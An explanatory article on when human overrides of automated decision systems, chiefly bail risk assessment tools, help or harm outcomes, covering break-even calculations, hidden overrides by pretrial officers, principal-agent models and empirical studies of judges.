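# Human Override of Automated Decision Systems and When It Degrades Their Performance

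## What counts as overriding an automated decision?

An automated decision system is software, or a fixed formula, that uses recorded data to make or recommend a decision. Courts use such systems when setting bail, tax offices when choosing whom to audit, and lenders when granting credit. Often, a person can overrule the system. An override is a human act that replaces the system's decision or recommendation in a particular case. Researchers have measured how overrides affect results in a fair number of settings, and their findings conflict. Some of this conflict is real, but some arises because they counted different acts as overrides or compared the results with different baselines.

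*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a report given to a bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The defendant had a risk score of 4 out of 6 for a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for missing a court date, and the system recommended release with regular visits to a pretrial services officer. The report also listed the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. The pretrial officer had added that the defendant was already out on release for similar charges, showed signs of mental illness and posed a threat to others, and had recommended a harsher course than the system did. If the judge reads this report and detains the defendant, she has overridden the system.

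### From records to a recommendation

The formula in that city assigns points to recorded inputs such as age, prior convictions, pending charges and parole status. The points add up to one score from 0 to 73 for missing court and another from 0 to 30 for a new arrest, and the city sorts each total into six bands. A threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes from one action to another, then turns a band into advice. A 6 on the new-arrest scale produces a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score, and anything lower produces a recommendation to release, with or without check-ins. If X is the recorded inputs, a(X) the score and s the threshold, the system recommends release if a(X) ≤ s and detention otherwise. None of this needs machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, conclude that most risk instruments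 now in use rest on older statistical methods.

A score differs from a recommendation. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which several American states use, computes its scores from nine factors by a public point system. It makes no recommendation, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from APPR, the organisation that supports the tool. Local officials write a matrix that attaches release conditions to the scores. In the City of New Orleans matrix, the two scores together give a risk level from I to V, and a flag for violence raises that level by one. The matrix recommends release at levels I, II and III, with no supervision, administrative supervision and standard supervision respectively. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

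The number of overrides in a court therefore depends on what its matrix can recommend. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells jurisdictions never to include detention in theirs. Where officials follow that advice, a judge who releases a high-scoring defendant has no recommendation to detain to override. In the mid-Atlantic city, the same release is an override. Angelova and colleagues found that judges there overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. Comparing that 18% with another court's rate means little without knowing the rules in both courts.

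A decision can also differ from the system's recommendation without being a reaction to it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received PSA-based recommendations of either cash bail or release on a signature in a random subset of bail hearings. Her decisions differed from the recommendation in about 24% of the cases where she had it, and from what the system would have recommended in about 30% of the cases where she did not. So most of the overrides in that court were probably disagreements that would have existed anyway.

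The judge's authority to depart is a form of discretion, the authority to decide by one's own judgement. Some officials have more discretion to override than others. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may override for any reason, while pretrial officers there may only recommend an override, in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes how pretrial officers in Virginia can enter a recommendation that differs from the tool's, but must justify it in writing and, under state guidelines, should depart from the tool in no more than 15% of cases.

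The usual argument for discretion is that a person has private information, meaning facts about a case that the system cannot see. These facts may be hidden only from the system. The defendant's homelessness was printed on the sheet for anyone in the courtroom to read, but the formula had no input for it. Private information also need not be useful. Angelova and colleagues use a broad category that includes both the officer's warnings, which they count as relevant to risk, and things like a defendant's looks or whether the local football team won that week. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat fatigue and demeanour as noise, separate from case facts such as a gang tattoo. Under either classification, a judge is exposed to relevant and irrelevant information at once, and when her extra facts are good enough to justify an override is a separate question.

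### What happens if the person does nothing

Much of the literature classifies human involvement by loops. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines *in the loop* as approving each decision, *on the loop* as monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and *over the loop* as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that a loop in engineering has a return path and decision systems don't, so the metaphor tells a reader little about who controls what. That objection seems right. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms but propose a better test, which is whether a decision results when the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no decision results, and a switch if one does but the person could have changed it. An official who signs everything is still a gate if nothing takes effect without the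 signature.

Ask that question of real systems and four arrangements cover most of them:

1. The person decides with advice. Bail works this way: the formula releases nobody and detains nobody until the judge acts.
2. The system decides unless a person objects. A clock runs, and the decision takes effect when it runs out.
3. The system decides and a person reviews appeals. The decision takes effect first, and a human looks only at the cases that somebody contests.
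4. The system runs and a person can only stop it. Stopping halts the sound decisions along with the bad ones.

Baum and Laux argue that advice and veto differ in kind, although an influential scale of automation levels places them one step apart. When a system only advises, an official who never gets to a file holds up the decision, whereas under a veto the same inaction lets the decision through. Appeals shift the burden to the person affected, who has to know that a decision exists and think it worth contesting, so errors in people's favour will rarely reach a reviewer.

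A stop button is strictly speaking not an override, since it replaces no particular decision. The EU's AI Act keeps the two powers apart as well. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has one clause on the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and another on the power to halt the system. The stop button still belongs in the discussion, because where a system acts faster than anyone can read its output, it may be the only control left while the system runs. (Whether legal duties of this sort work is a separate matter.)

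### The case, the threshold and the goal

One machine can combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could react. Nobody can override that braking in the moment, but a person can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are. People can intervene at three levels: the single case, the parameters (including the threshold), and the goal, which is the outcome the system exists to predict or bring about.

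Changing a tool's parameters can have a larger effect than many decisions on individual cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines an immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool immediately began recommending detention much more often, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Anyone who looked only at case-level overrides would have seen a stable, compliant office and missed the important change to the tool.

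The levels also overlap, because someone who can act only on single cases may disagree with a rule that applies to all of them. In the model of Angelova and colleagues, the judge estimates each defendant's risk from the score, the recommendation, the recorded inputs and her private information, and she releases everyone whose estimated risk is below her own threshold. She can depart from the system for two reasons. She may rank the defendants' risk differently, or she may accept the system's ranking but want more people detained, in which case her overrides lower the threshold one defendant at a time. Only the difference in ranking tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

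Overrides in individual cases can also reflect disagreement about goals. One Virginia officer told Riley that she would not recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user with no family or job, because the person would end up back in custody or dead. She was considering the defendant's survival, while the tool's goal concerns rearrest and missed court dates. Her concern is understandable, but acting on it changed the system's goal in her cases and nobody else's. If most overrides in an office lean the same way, staff probably disagree with the threshold or the goal, and changing those openly would at least treat like cases alike. Political steering mostly works by changing the threshold or the goal, and it has its own difficulties.

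### Overrides that leave no record

Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions, and much of what she found would never appear in override statistics. One officer said that when a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, the officer would "go back and play with it", changing the entries for employment or drug history to see whether the result changed, and sometimes keeping the new entries. An analyst would count such a case as compliance, because the officer appears to have followed the recommendation in the file.

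It isn't always clear where such tampering begins. One officer in a Virginia agency said a defendant counts as employed at 20 hours of work a week, and another in the same agency said 30. This inconsistency affects scores, but neither officer was overriding anything. An entry becomes a hidden override when the officer picks it for the result it produces. Riley uses "override" more broadly, for all the ways pretrial workers shape inputs and outputs.

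People can also leave the output unchanged but not act on it. Riley cites earlier studies in which police officers ignored the "hot spots" that predictive software had flagged for patrol. Or people can keep the system from producing an output at all. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had refused, to avoid having to arrange the interview. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate.

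Official override rates are therefore better read as minimums. Limits on formal overrides may even lower the recorded rate without lowering the real one. Under Virginia's 15% guideline, officers could still send the court remarks about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which influence the judge but do not count as overrides. Kentucky moved its scoring into state-run call centres, which removes many chances to adjust an entry, but its officers still have plenty of room to argue for a different outcome in the investigative reports they write for judges.

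### Better than what?

Later evidence uses three benchmarks: the system alone, the person alone, and the two together. Results on one do not carry over to the others. Suppose that in 100 cases a person working alone makes 30 mistakes, the system alone makes 20, and the person with the system's advice makes 25. The advice helps the person avoid five mistakes, but letting the person overrule the system leads to five more than the system would make alone. A vendor and a critic of human discretion could each quote these figures accurately and seem to contradict each other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report this pattern in a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen, in which people who received algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm.

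A system that is worse than the person overall may still help if it makes mistakes in different cases and the person can tell which ones. Even an excellent recommendation has no effect if the judge never looks at it. An agency deciding whether to adopt a system should compare how well the person does with the system and without it. An agency that already has the system and is deciding whether to allow overrides should compare the person using the system with the system alone. Much of the argument over bail algorithms comes from using one of these comparisons to answer the other question.

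All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what a mistake is. Even with accuracy, the easiest measure, the choice of threshold trades one kind of error for another. If a court lowers its threshold for detention, it detains more people who would have caused no trouble but releases fewer who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative, and no amount of data can settle it.

Making decisions fairer can make them less accurate, and improving one measure of fairness can worsen another. In an invented example, a formula flags defendants it predicts would offend if released. In one group of 100, 40 would offend; the formula flags 40 people and is right about 24. In a second group of 100, 20 would offend; it flags 20 and is right about 12. In both groups, 60% of flags are correct and the formula catches 60% of future offenders. Yet it wrongly flags 16 of the 60 people who would not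 have offended in the first group (27%) and 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). A judge could even out these errors by releasing more of the people flagged in the first group. But unless she has private information that helps her pick out those who would not offend, she will then catch a smaller share of future offenders in that group than in the second. When groups offend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can equalize all of these measures.

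Legitimacy is a separate matter, which concerns whether the right person decided, on grounds the law allows, and in a way that others can contest. The officer who alters an employment entry may well be right about the defendant, but the defence lawyer receives a score that looks computed and cannot contest a judgement she doesn't know anyone made. A judge who explains a detention in open court may be wrong, but the defendant at least knows whose reasoning to challenge. Another officer told Riley about recommending against bond in rape cases so that the judge would be responsible for any release. That moves responsibility into a courtroom, where the public can watch, but the officer made the recommendation for fear of blame.

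## When can an override improve on the system?

For an agency that already runs an automated system, the benchmark is how well the system performs without overrides. Whether overrides improve on that depends mostly on how often the overruled recommendations were wrong. Even an experienced, careful official can do harm if she overrules too many correct recommendations.

### The break-even share

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hire an applicant. To override is to flip the answer. If the recommendation was wrong, the flip removes an error, and if it was right, the flip creates one. Let p be the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong, F the cost of an error removed and C the cost of an error created. The average override gains pF and loses (1 − p)C, so overriding pays when

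p > C/(C + F).

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the share of overridden recommendations that must be wrong for the overrides to do no net harm. If the error removed and the error created are equally harmful, it is one half. If the error removed does four times as much harm as the error created (F = 4C), it falls to 20%, so overrides that are mistaken three times out of four still do a little good.

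Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 150 wrong, both kinds of error are equally serious, and staff override 100 recommendations. If they choose the 100 at random, they will fix about 15 errors and create about 85, raising the total from 150 to about 220. To keep the total at 150, half of the cases they override must be system errors, 3.3 times the base rate of 15%. They would have to catch a third of the system's errors while reversing fewer than 6% of its correct decisions.

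Overrides are less likely to improve on a more accurate system. They reduce errors only if more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong. If the system errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, half is ten times the base rate, and overriding 100 cases at random would raise the total from 50 errors to 140. An override policy that worked with a crude formula can therefore do damage once the agency buys a better one, even if the staff are as good as before.

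An average can also hide useful overrides. Suppose that in the original example, staff make 40 of their 100 overrides because of a specific fact in the file, and 32 of those are right. They make the other 60 on a general feeling about the case, and 12 of those are right. Together the overrides fix 44 errors and create 56, so the office ends up with 162 errors, 12 more than the software alone. If staff had made only the first 40 overrides, the office would have had 126 errors.

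The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a company whose managers get hiring recommendations, and assign separate losses to turning away a good worker and hiring a bad one. If turning away a good worker does four times as much harm, a manager who overrules recommendations to reject breaks even if 20% of those overrides are correct, but one who overrules recommendations to hire needs 80% to be correct. These break-even rates always add up to 100%, so they differ whenever the two errors do unequal harm, and a single accuracy target for all of an office's overrides is a poor idea.

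If a system's probabilities are accurate and its designers knew the costs, it already recommends hiring anyone with more than a 20% chance of being good. Everyone it rejects has a lower chance, given the recorded data, so a manager who overrules a rejection using the same data loses on average. To do better, she needs a fact that isn't in the data. Almost any favourable fact is enough for an applicant whom the system puts at 18%, but for one at 2%, the fact would have to be about 12 times as common among good workers as among bad ones.

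### When the answer is a number

Many systems produce an estimate, such as a sales forecast or the value of a house, instead of a yes or no. A person can move the estimate part of the way towards her own, and there is a definite answer to how far she should move it.

Suppose a system's valuations have errors with a spread (standard deviation) of 10, in thousands of dollars, and a valuer's have a spread of 15. Neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, since both miss some of the same things. Give the valuer's figure a weight w and the system's figure the rest. Writing σp and σs for the two spreads and ρ for the correlation, the squared spread of the blend is

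w²σp² + (1 − w)²σs² + 2w(1 − w)ρσpσs,

and the weight that makes it smallest is

w = (σs² − ρσsσp)/(σs² + σp² − 2ρσsσp).

With these numbers, w = (100 − 75)/(100 + 225 − 150) = 25/175, or about 14%. If the system values a house at $300,000 and the valuer says $314,000, the best estimate is $302,000. Blending this way cuts the spread only slightly, from 10 to about 9.8. Giving the valuer's figure a weight above about 29% makes the result worse than the system alone. A plain average of the two figures has a spread of 10.9, and replacing the system's figure with the valuer's every time gives a spread of 15.

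The correlation between the valuer's errors and the system's matters as much as her skill. If the errors were uncorrelated, her best weight would be 31% and the spread would drop to 8.3. If the correlation were above two thirds (the ratio of the two spreads), her best weight would be negative, and giving her estimate any positive weight would increase the spread.

Blending a person's estimate with the system's helps even when the person is clearly the weaker judge, because the errors they don't share partly cancel. An override loses that benefit because it replaces the system's error with the person's. It therefore helps only when the person's estimate is the better of the two, and the person has to know when that is. For example, a valuer who has seen that a house's kitchen burned down last week should use her own figure instead of moving the system's figure 14% of the way towards it.

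### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic version of such a case in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts like his age and academic subject. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the formula.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula because it raises the chance that the prediction is wrong well above the break-even share. The formula's prediction that the professor will go out fails on one night in ten. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, a new fact has to raise that chance above one half, so it must be more than nine times as common on nights when he stays home as on nights when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this threshold. Suppose instead that he looked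 tired at lunch, and that this is twice as common on nights he stays home. The chance that he stays home then rises from 10% to 18%, so the formula's prediction should stand, even though his tiredness is also private information that points toward his staying home.

A broken leg is also too rare to be reflected in the formula, and anyone can check for it without a theory of the professor's character. But people tend to see such exceptions where there are none. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

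Meehl's book started a long line of research comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical or mechanical prediction, which uses a formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians often did as well as the formula but seldom did much better. The problem seems to be that people collect information well enough but are less good at combining it, which suggests that an observation is sometimes more useful as an input to the formula than as a reason to overrule it.

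These studies mostly compare a person working alone with a formula working alone. Evidence on the two together is more useful for judging overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found 53 articles reporting how people did alone, how the algorithm did alone and how people did with its help. Only 16 of them found complementarity, meaning that people with the algorithm's help did better than either alone. This count does not distinguish small losses from large ones, and the tasks vary.

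Whether an override can improve on the system also depends partly on what the system recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess asked people online to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and gave different participants different recommendation algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. They outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone.

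### Who should have the last word?

Economists have studied a similar problem between bosses and subordinates. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who can reverse any proposal will still approve most of them if she knows little about the alternatives, because her own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has the real authority, as also happens when the boss is overloaded or has to decide in a hurry. Similarly, an official with 200 files to sign by five o'clock has real authority over very few of them, even though she has the formal authority to override her software on any file.

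In Aghion and Tirole's theory, overruling also does harm that error counts leave out. A subordinate puts effort into finding a good project partly because he expects to get it approved. If his boss studies the options herself and often overrules him, his effort is less likely to lead to approval, so he makes less of it. Giving him the decision permanently restores his initiative, but she loses control. How much that loss matters to her depends on how well his favourite project suits her too, which they call congruence.

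*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a boss does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask him for advice, as long as their goals don't differ too much relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto when she delegates typically lowers her payoff unless the conflict of goals is extreme. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2007), however, a veto beats delegation at any feasible difference in goals if the threat of it stops the subordinate from proposing poor projects that he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough.

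Neither effect is likely to arise by itself when the subordinate is software, because a formula produces the same score whether or not someone can veto it. Its designers might change it in response to frequent vetoes, but more slowly. The theory fits better when the roles are reversed and a person supplies facts to a system that makes the final decision, because the person then has a reason to slant them. The Virginia pretrial officers did this when they altered an employment entry to see whether the recommendation changed.

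Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI system into the Aghion and Tirole model. With probability E the AI learns what every option is worth, and it then picks the one that is best for the organisation, worth B. The person learns the same with probability e, which rises with her effort, and picks her own favourite, which is worth only αB to the organisation. The fraction α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well her goals match. Whoever has the last word uses the other's finding if they have none of their own, and if neither learns anything the organisation gets nothing. Its expected payoff is

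- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the person has the last word;
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has it.

If e were the same in both cases, the second payoff would be at least as large as the first. The difference, eE(1 − α)B, is the value of letting the AI's choice prevail whenever both have an answer. So in this model the only reason to give the person the final decision is that it makes her work harder. When the AI decides, her findings count only if the AI has none, and she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

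As an invented example, let B be 100 and α be 0.8. The person's own best outcome is worth 0.5 to her, the organisation's favourite is worth 0.25, and effort e reduces her payoff by e²/2. If the AI finds the answer 40% of the time (E = 0.4), she finds it 40% of the time when she has the last word and 30% when the AI does. The organisation gets 56 if she decides and 54.4 if the AI does. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the organisation gets about 73.3 if she decides and 73.6 if the AI does. The differences are small, and all four payoffs are well above the 40 that she would produce with no AI. Once E reaches α, the organisation does better giving the AI the last word, however hard she would have worked.

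Athey and colleagues show in a theoretical model that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, because a weaker one keeps people alert. It may even prefer an AI biased towards options its staff dislike, because they will then work to avoid its choices. A court or tax office would probably struggle to defend either preference in public, and the result comes from theory alone. The model also leaves out most of what makes overrides attractive. In its basic form, an AI that reports an answer always has the right one, so overriding that answer can't improve on it. Elsewhere in the paper, Athey and colleagues do say that a driver may cope better than a self-driving truck with an unusual street layout around construction.

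Still, the effort result matters for the break-even share because it means that p isn't a fixed trait of the staff. If people check less when the system gets better, their overrides can get worse just as the break-even share rises.

### Overrides that look like errors

Everything so far takes the values of F and C as known, but people disagree about them and can therefore reach opposite conclusions from correct calculations. Suppose staff override 100 recommendations, correcting 30 missed cases and creating 70 false alarms. An analyst who counts all errors equally concludes that the overrides did harm. The staff think a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so they count 120 units of harm avoided and 70 caused.

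Angelova and colleagues compare bail judges at equal release rates, which accounts for disagreements about how many people to release. But the comparison still depends on every judge ranking defendants by the same criterion. A judge may care more about new arrests than about missed court dates, or she may favour some defendants for reasons the law doesn't allow. A judge who favours defendants in this way falls short of her legal mandate, but she doesn't necessarily predict badly. Angelova and colleagues tested for both possibilities and think neither is likely to explain their results.

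The law helped them because it gives bail judges in that city a single permitted goal. At sentencing, a judge may lawfully pursue several goals, and the tools often cover only some of them. College admissions have the same difficulty. An admissions officer who overrules a grade-predicting formula to admit a gifted cellist has made a mistake only if the college's sole aim is to admit students who will get good grades.

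An override isn't justified just because the person making it has a different goal. The hiring managers in McLaughlin and Spiess may prefer applicants they get on with, and the truck driver in Athey and colleagues may want to go through a friend's town for lunch. Those overrides are errors from the company's point of view, even if they work perfectly for the people who make them. Whether a different goal justifies an override depends on who has the right to set the goal, which can't be determined from accuracy data.

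The distribution of a judge's overrides can help show whether she disagrees with the tool's threshold or with its ranking. If she disagrees only with the threshold, her overrides will cluster near it. Overrides scattered across the whole range of scores mean that she is ranking people differently, as the judges in the mid-Atlantic city were, though she may be ranking them by something other than the outcome the tool predicts.

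### Conditions that favour overrides

Private information helps most when the formula's inputs don't already reflect it. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for any degree of overlap between the manager's information and the algorithm's, but overlap can lead people to count the same fact twice. For example, a judge may mark a defendant down for a missed court date that the score already includes. A fact deserves weight only for what it adds to the score, and a person who doesn't know what went into the score can't tell how much that is.

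Staff can improve on a formula with less skill at spotting its errors when circumstances have changed. A formula summarises past cases, so its error rate can jump in the affected cases when a law changes or a town's main employer closes. If the rate rises from 5% to 40%, staff need to find errors at only 1.25 times the base rate, rather than ten times. They may also notice the change months before it shows up in the data. But if the change affects every case, somebody should adjust the formula or switch it off, since overriding one file at a time is only a stopgap.

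Overrides can improve on the system when the cost of a mistake varies from case to case and the system ignores the variation. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks card payments. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs $100. Wrongly blocking a customer costs $20 in annoyance if the customer is at home, but $300 if the customer is stranded abroad. A clerk who lifts a block breaks even when the payment is 83% likely to be legitimate in the first case, and 25% likely in the second. If she knows where the customer is, she can improve on a filter that treats the two cases alike, even if she predicts fraud no better than it does.

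The last condition is feedback, which is often one-sided. A manager who hires somebody against the system's advice will find out how that person does. If she rejects somebody the system recommended, she will probably never learn whether she was right, so she can improve only at the first kind of override. Even with full feedback, people learn slowly if they make few overrides. After 100 overrides, an official who has been right half the time knows her true success rate to within about 10 percentage points. After 20, the margin is about 22 points, which is too wide to show whether her overrides help or do harm.

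## Do judges improve on the risk scores they overrule?

Bail is a good setting for testing overrides because judges decide thousands of cases a year, the law often gives them a single goal, and the court soon learns whether a released defendant returned to court or was arrested again. The tools also make many mistakes that a judge could catch. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool ranks a random defendant who would offend above a random defendant who wouldn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It is hard to find out whether judges catch the tools' mistakes because some of the outcomes are always missing.

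### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge detains somebody, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The data therefore contain outcomes only for people whom judges released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a formula would also release 80, including 70 of the same people. The judge releases 10 people whom the formula would detain, and detains 10 whom it would release. Of the 70 people both would release, 7 miss court or are rearrested, as do 3 of the 10 whom only the judge releases, so her misconduct rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The formula's rate depends on the 10 people whom only it would release. If none of them would have missed court or been rearrested, its rate is 7 out of 80 (8.8%), and if all of them would have, it is 17 out of 80 (21.3%). The formula has a lower rate than the judge if fewer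 than 3 of the 10 would have, but court records can't show how many that is because the judge detained them.

An analyst might estimate how many detainees would have offended by looking at released defendants with the same scores. This method assumes that anything the judge knew beyond the score was worthless, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. If 10% of the released defendants with those scores offended, he would count one offence among the 10 detainees, and the formula would do better than the judge, with 8 out of 80. But if the judge detained these people because of something she saw, such as a threat to a witness, 5 of them might have offended, and the formula would do worse, with 12 out of 80.

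In real data, not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released can make it impossible to tell whether judges did better than the algorithm. For the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, assuming first that none of the detained defendants would have offended and then that all of them would have. The share ranged from 0% to 98% between these two extremes.

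Researchers can get round this problem by comparing judges. If cases are assigned at random, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of defendants. The people a lenient judge releases then show how some of the people a strict judge detained would have behaved. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which became the benchmark for later work. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated the results of letting it decide. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the jailing rate by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not only the riskiest.

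Those judges did not have the model's advice, and the model was more advanced than the tools most courts use. The study shows that judges' unaided predictions could be much better, but it doesn't show what happens when judges see a risk score and overrule it.

### Sixty-two judges and one formula

Angelova and colleagues studied overrides directly, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The court runs around the clock with judges working in rotation, so the choice of judge is close to random for people arrested at the same place and time.

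Angelova and colleagues start with everyone at or below a given score, such as all the defendants the formula would release. If a judge released everyone in that group, the misconduct rate among them would be the formula's rate, because no outcomes would be missing. For low scores, there is usually such a judge. For higher scores, they plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share of the group she released, fit a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants the formula would release and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this at other scores gives the formula's misconduct rate at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%, so they can compare each judge with the formula at her own release rate.

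Comparing at equal release rates also avoids the problem of the break-even share, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the judge and the formula release the same number of people, then for every person she detains whom the formula would release, she releases one whom it would detain. If she releases one fewer future offender than the formula, she must also detain one fewer harmless person. She makes either fewer of both errors than the formula or more of both, so the comparison doesn't require deciding which error is worse.

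On average the judges did worse. Their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula and the other 10% beat it, while 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues keep the 90% and the 10%, and say that "most" judges' overrides were no better than random.

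The 90% figure is more certain than the 69%. It has a standard error of about 6 points and changes little under a different method. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, and allowed for every possibility beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

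In the working paper, the defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for releasing everybody. Releasing everybody would still produce more offenders, about 14.7 per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. But the 17 additional releases would add only 1.5 offenders, which implies that about 9% of the detainees would have offended, a lower rate than among the people the judges released. The 9% is rough, since an error of one point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points. Still, if the judges were choosing well, the detainees should have a much higher rate than the people released.

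The results come from a court where judges had little extra information. They usually decided from the printed report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor. Judges who question defendants and hear from both sides might find better reasons to override. But the formula left room for improvement even without extra information, since a machine-learning model using the same inputs would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average. About 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

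### What the better judges did differently

The data are too noisy to identify most of the good judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the high-skill group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the formula was below 90%. This test is generous, and some judges in the group may not beat the formula. Overall, the misconduct rate under these judges was still 1.5 points lower than under the formula, while the rate under the other judges was 3.5 points higher. A judge who was one point worse than another in the first half of her cases was about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck can't explain most of the gap between judges.

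Judges in the high-skill group overrode the formula about as often as the other judges, and at similar scores. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts that the formula used. Experience, party, gender, race, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 62 judges.

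The groups seem to have differed in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded inputs alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the formula. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges would therefore have made better decisions if they had applied their own usual standards mechanically. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to predict the decisions of the judges in their study reduced crime more than those judges did.

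The weaker judges seem to have given the wrong weight to facts in the pretrial reports. They were more likely than the better judges to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or people about whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct. Occasionally a judge had a case in which someone out on bail was accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime, usually after a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

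The two groups also attached different conditions to release. At the same risk score, weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail, which requires a guess about what the defendant can afford. The better judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision itself reduces misconduct, judges who order it will have lower misconduct rates without being any better at choosing whom to release. Part of the better judges' advantage could therefore come from these conditions rather than from private information.

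### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial can deal with selective labels without extrapolating across judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues published one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and the figures here come from their October 2024 preprint. In 1,891 bail hearings, chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA-based recommendation. The two halves of the trial should therefore contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. Nobody knows that share, but comparing the two halves cancels it out.

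A hypothetical example with 1,000 hearings in each half shows how. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750 people on a signature and 150 of them offend. With it, she releases 740 and 140 offend. In both halves, 600 releases go well. Since both halves began with the same number of harmless people, she must have demanded cash from the same number of them in each. The only change in her errors is therefore 10 fewer releases that went wrong, so the recommendation has removed 10 errors, although her total number of errors cannot be known.

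In the real trial, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the tool by 5.6 points, but Ben-Michael and colleagues detected no change in her error rate.

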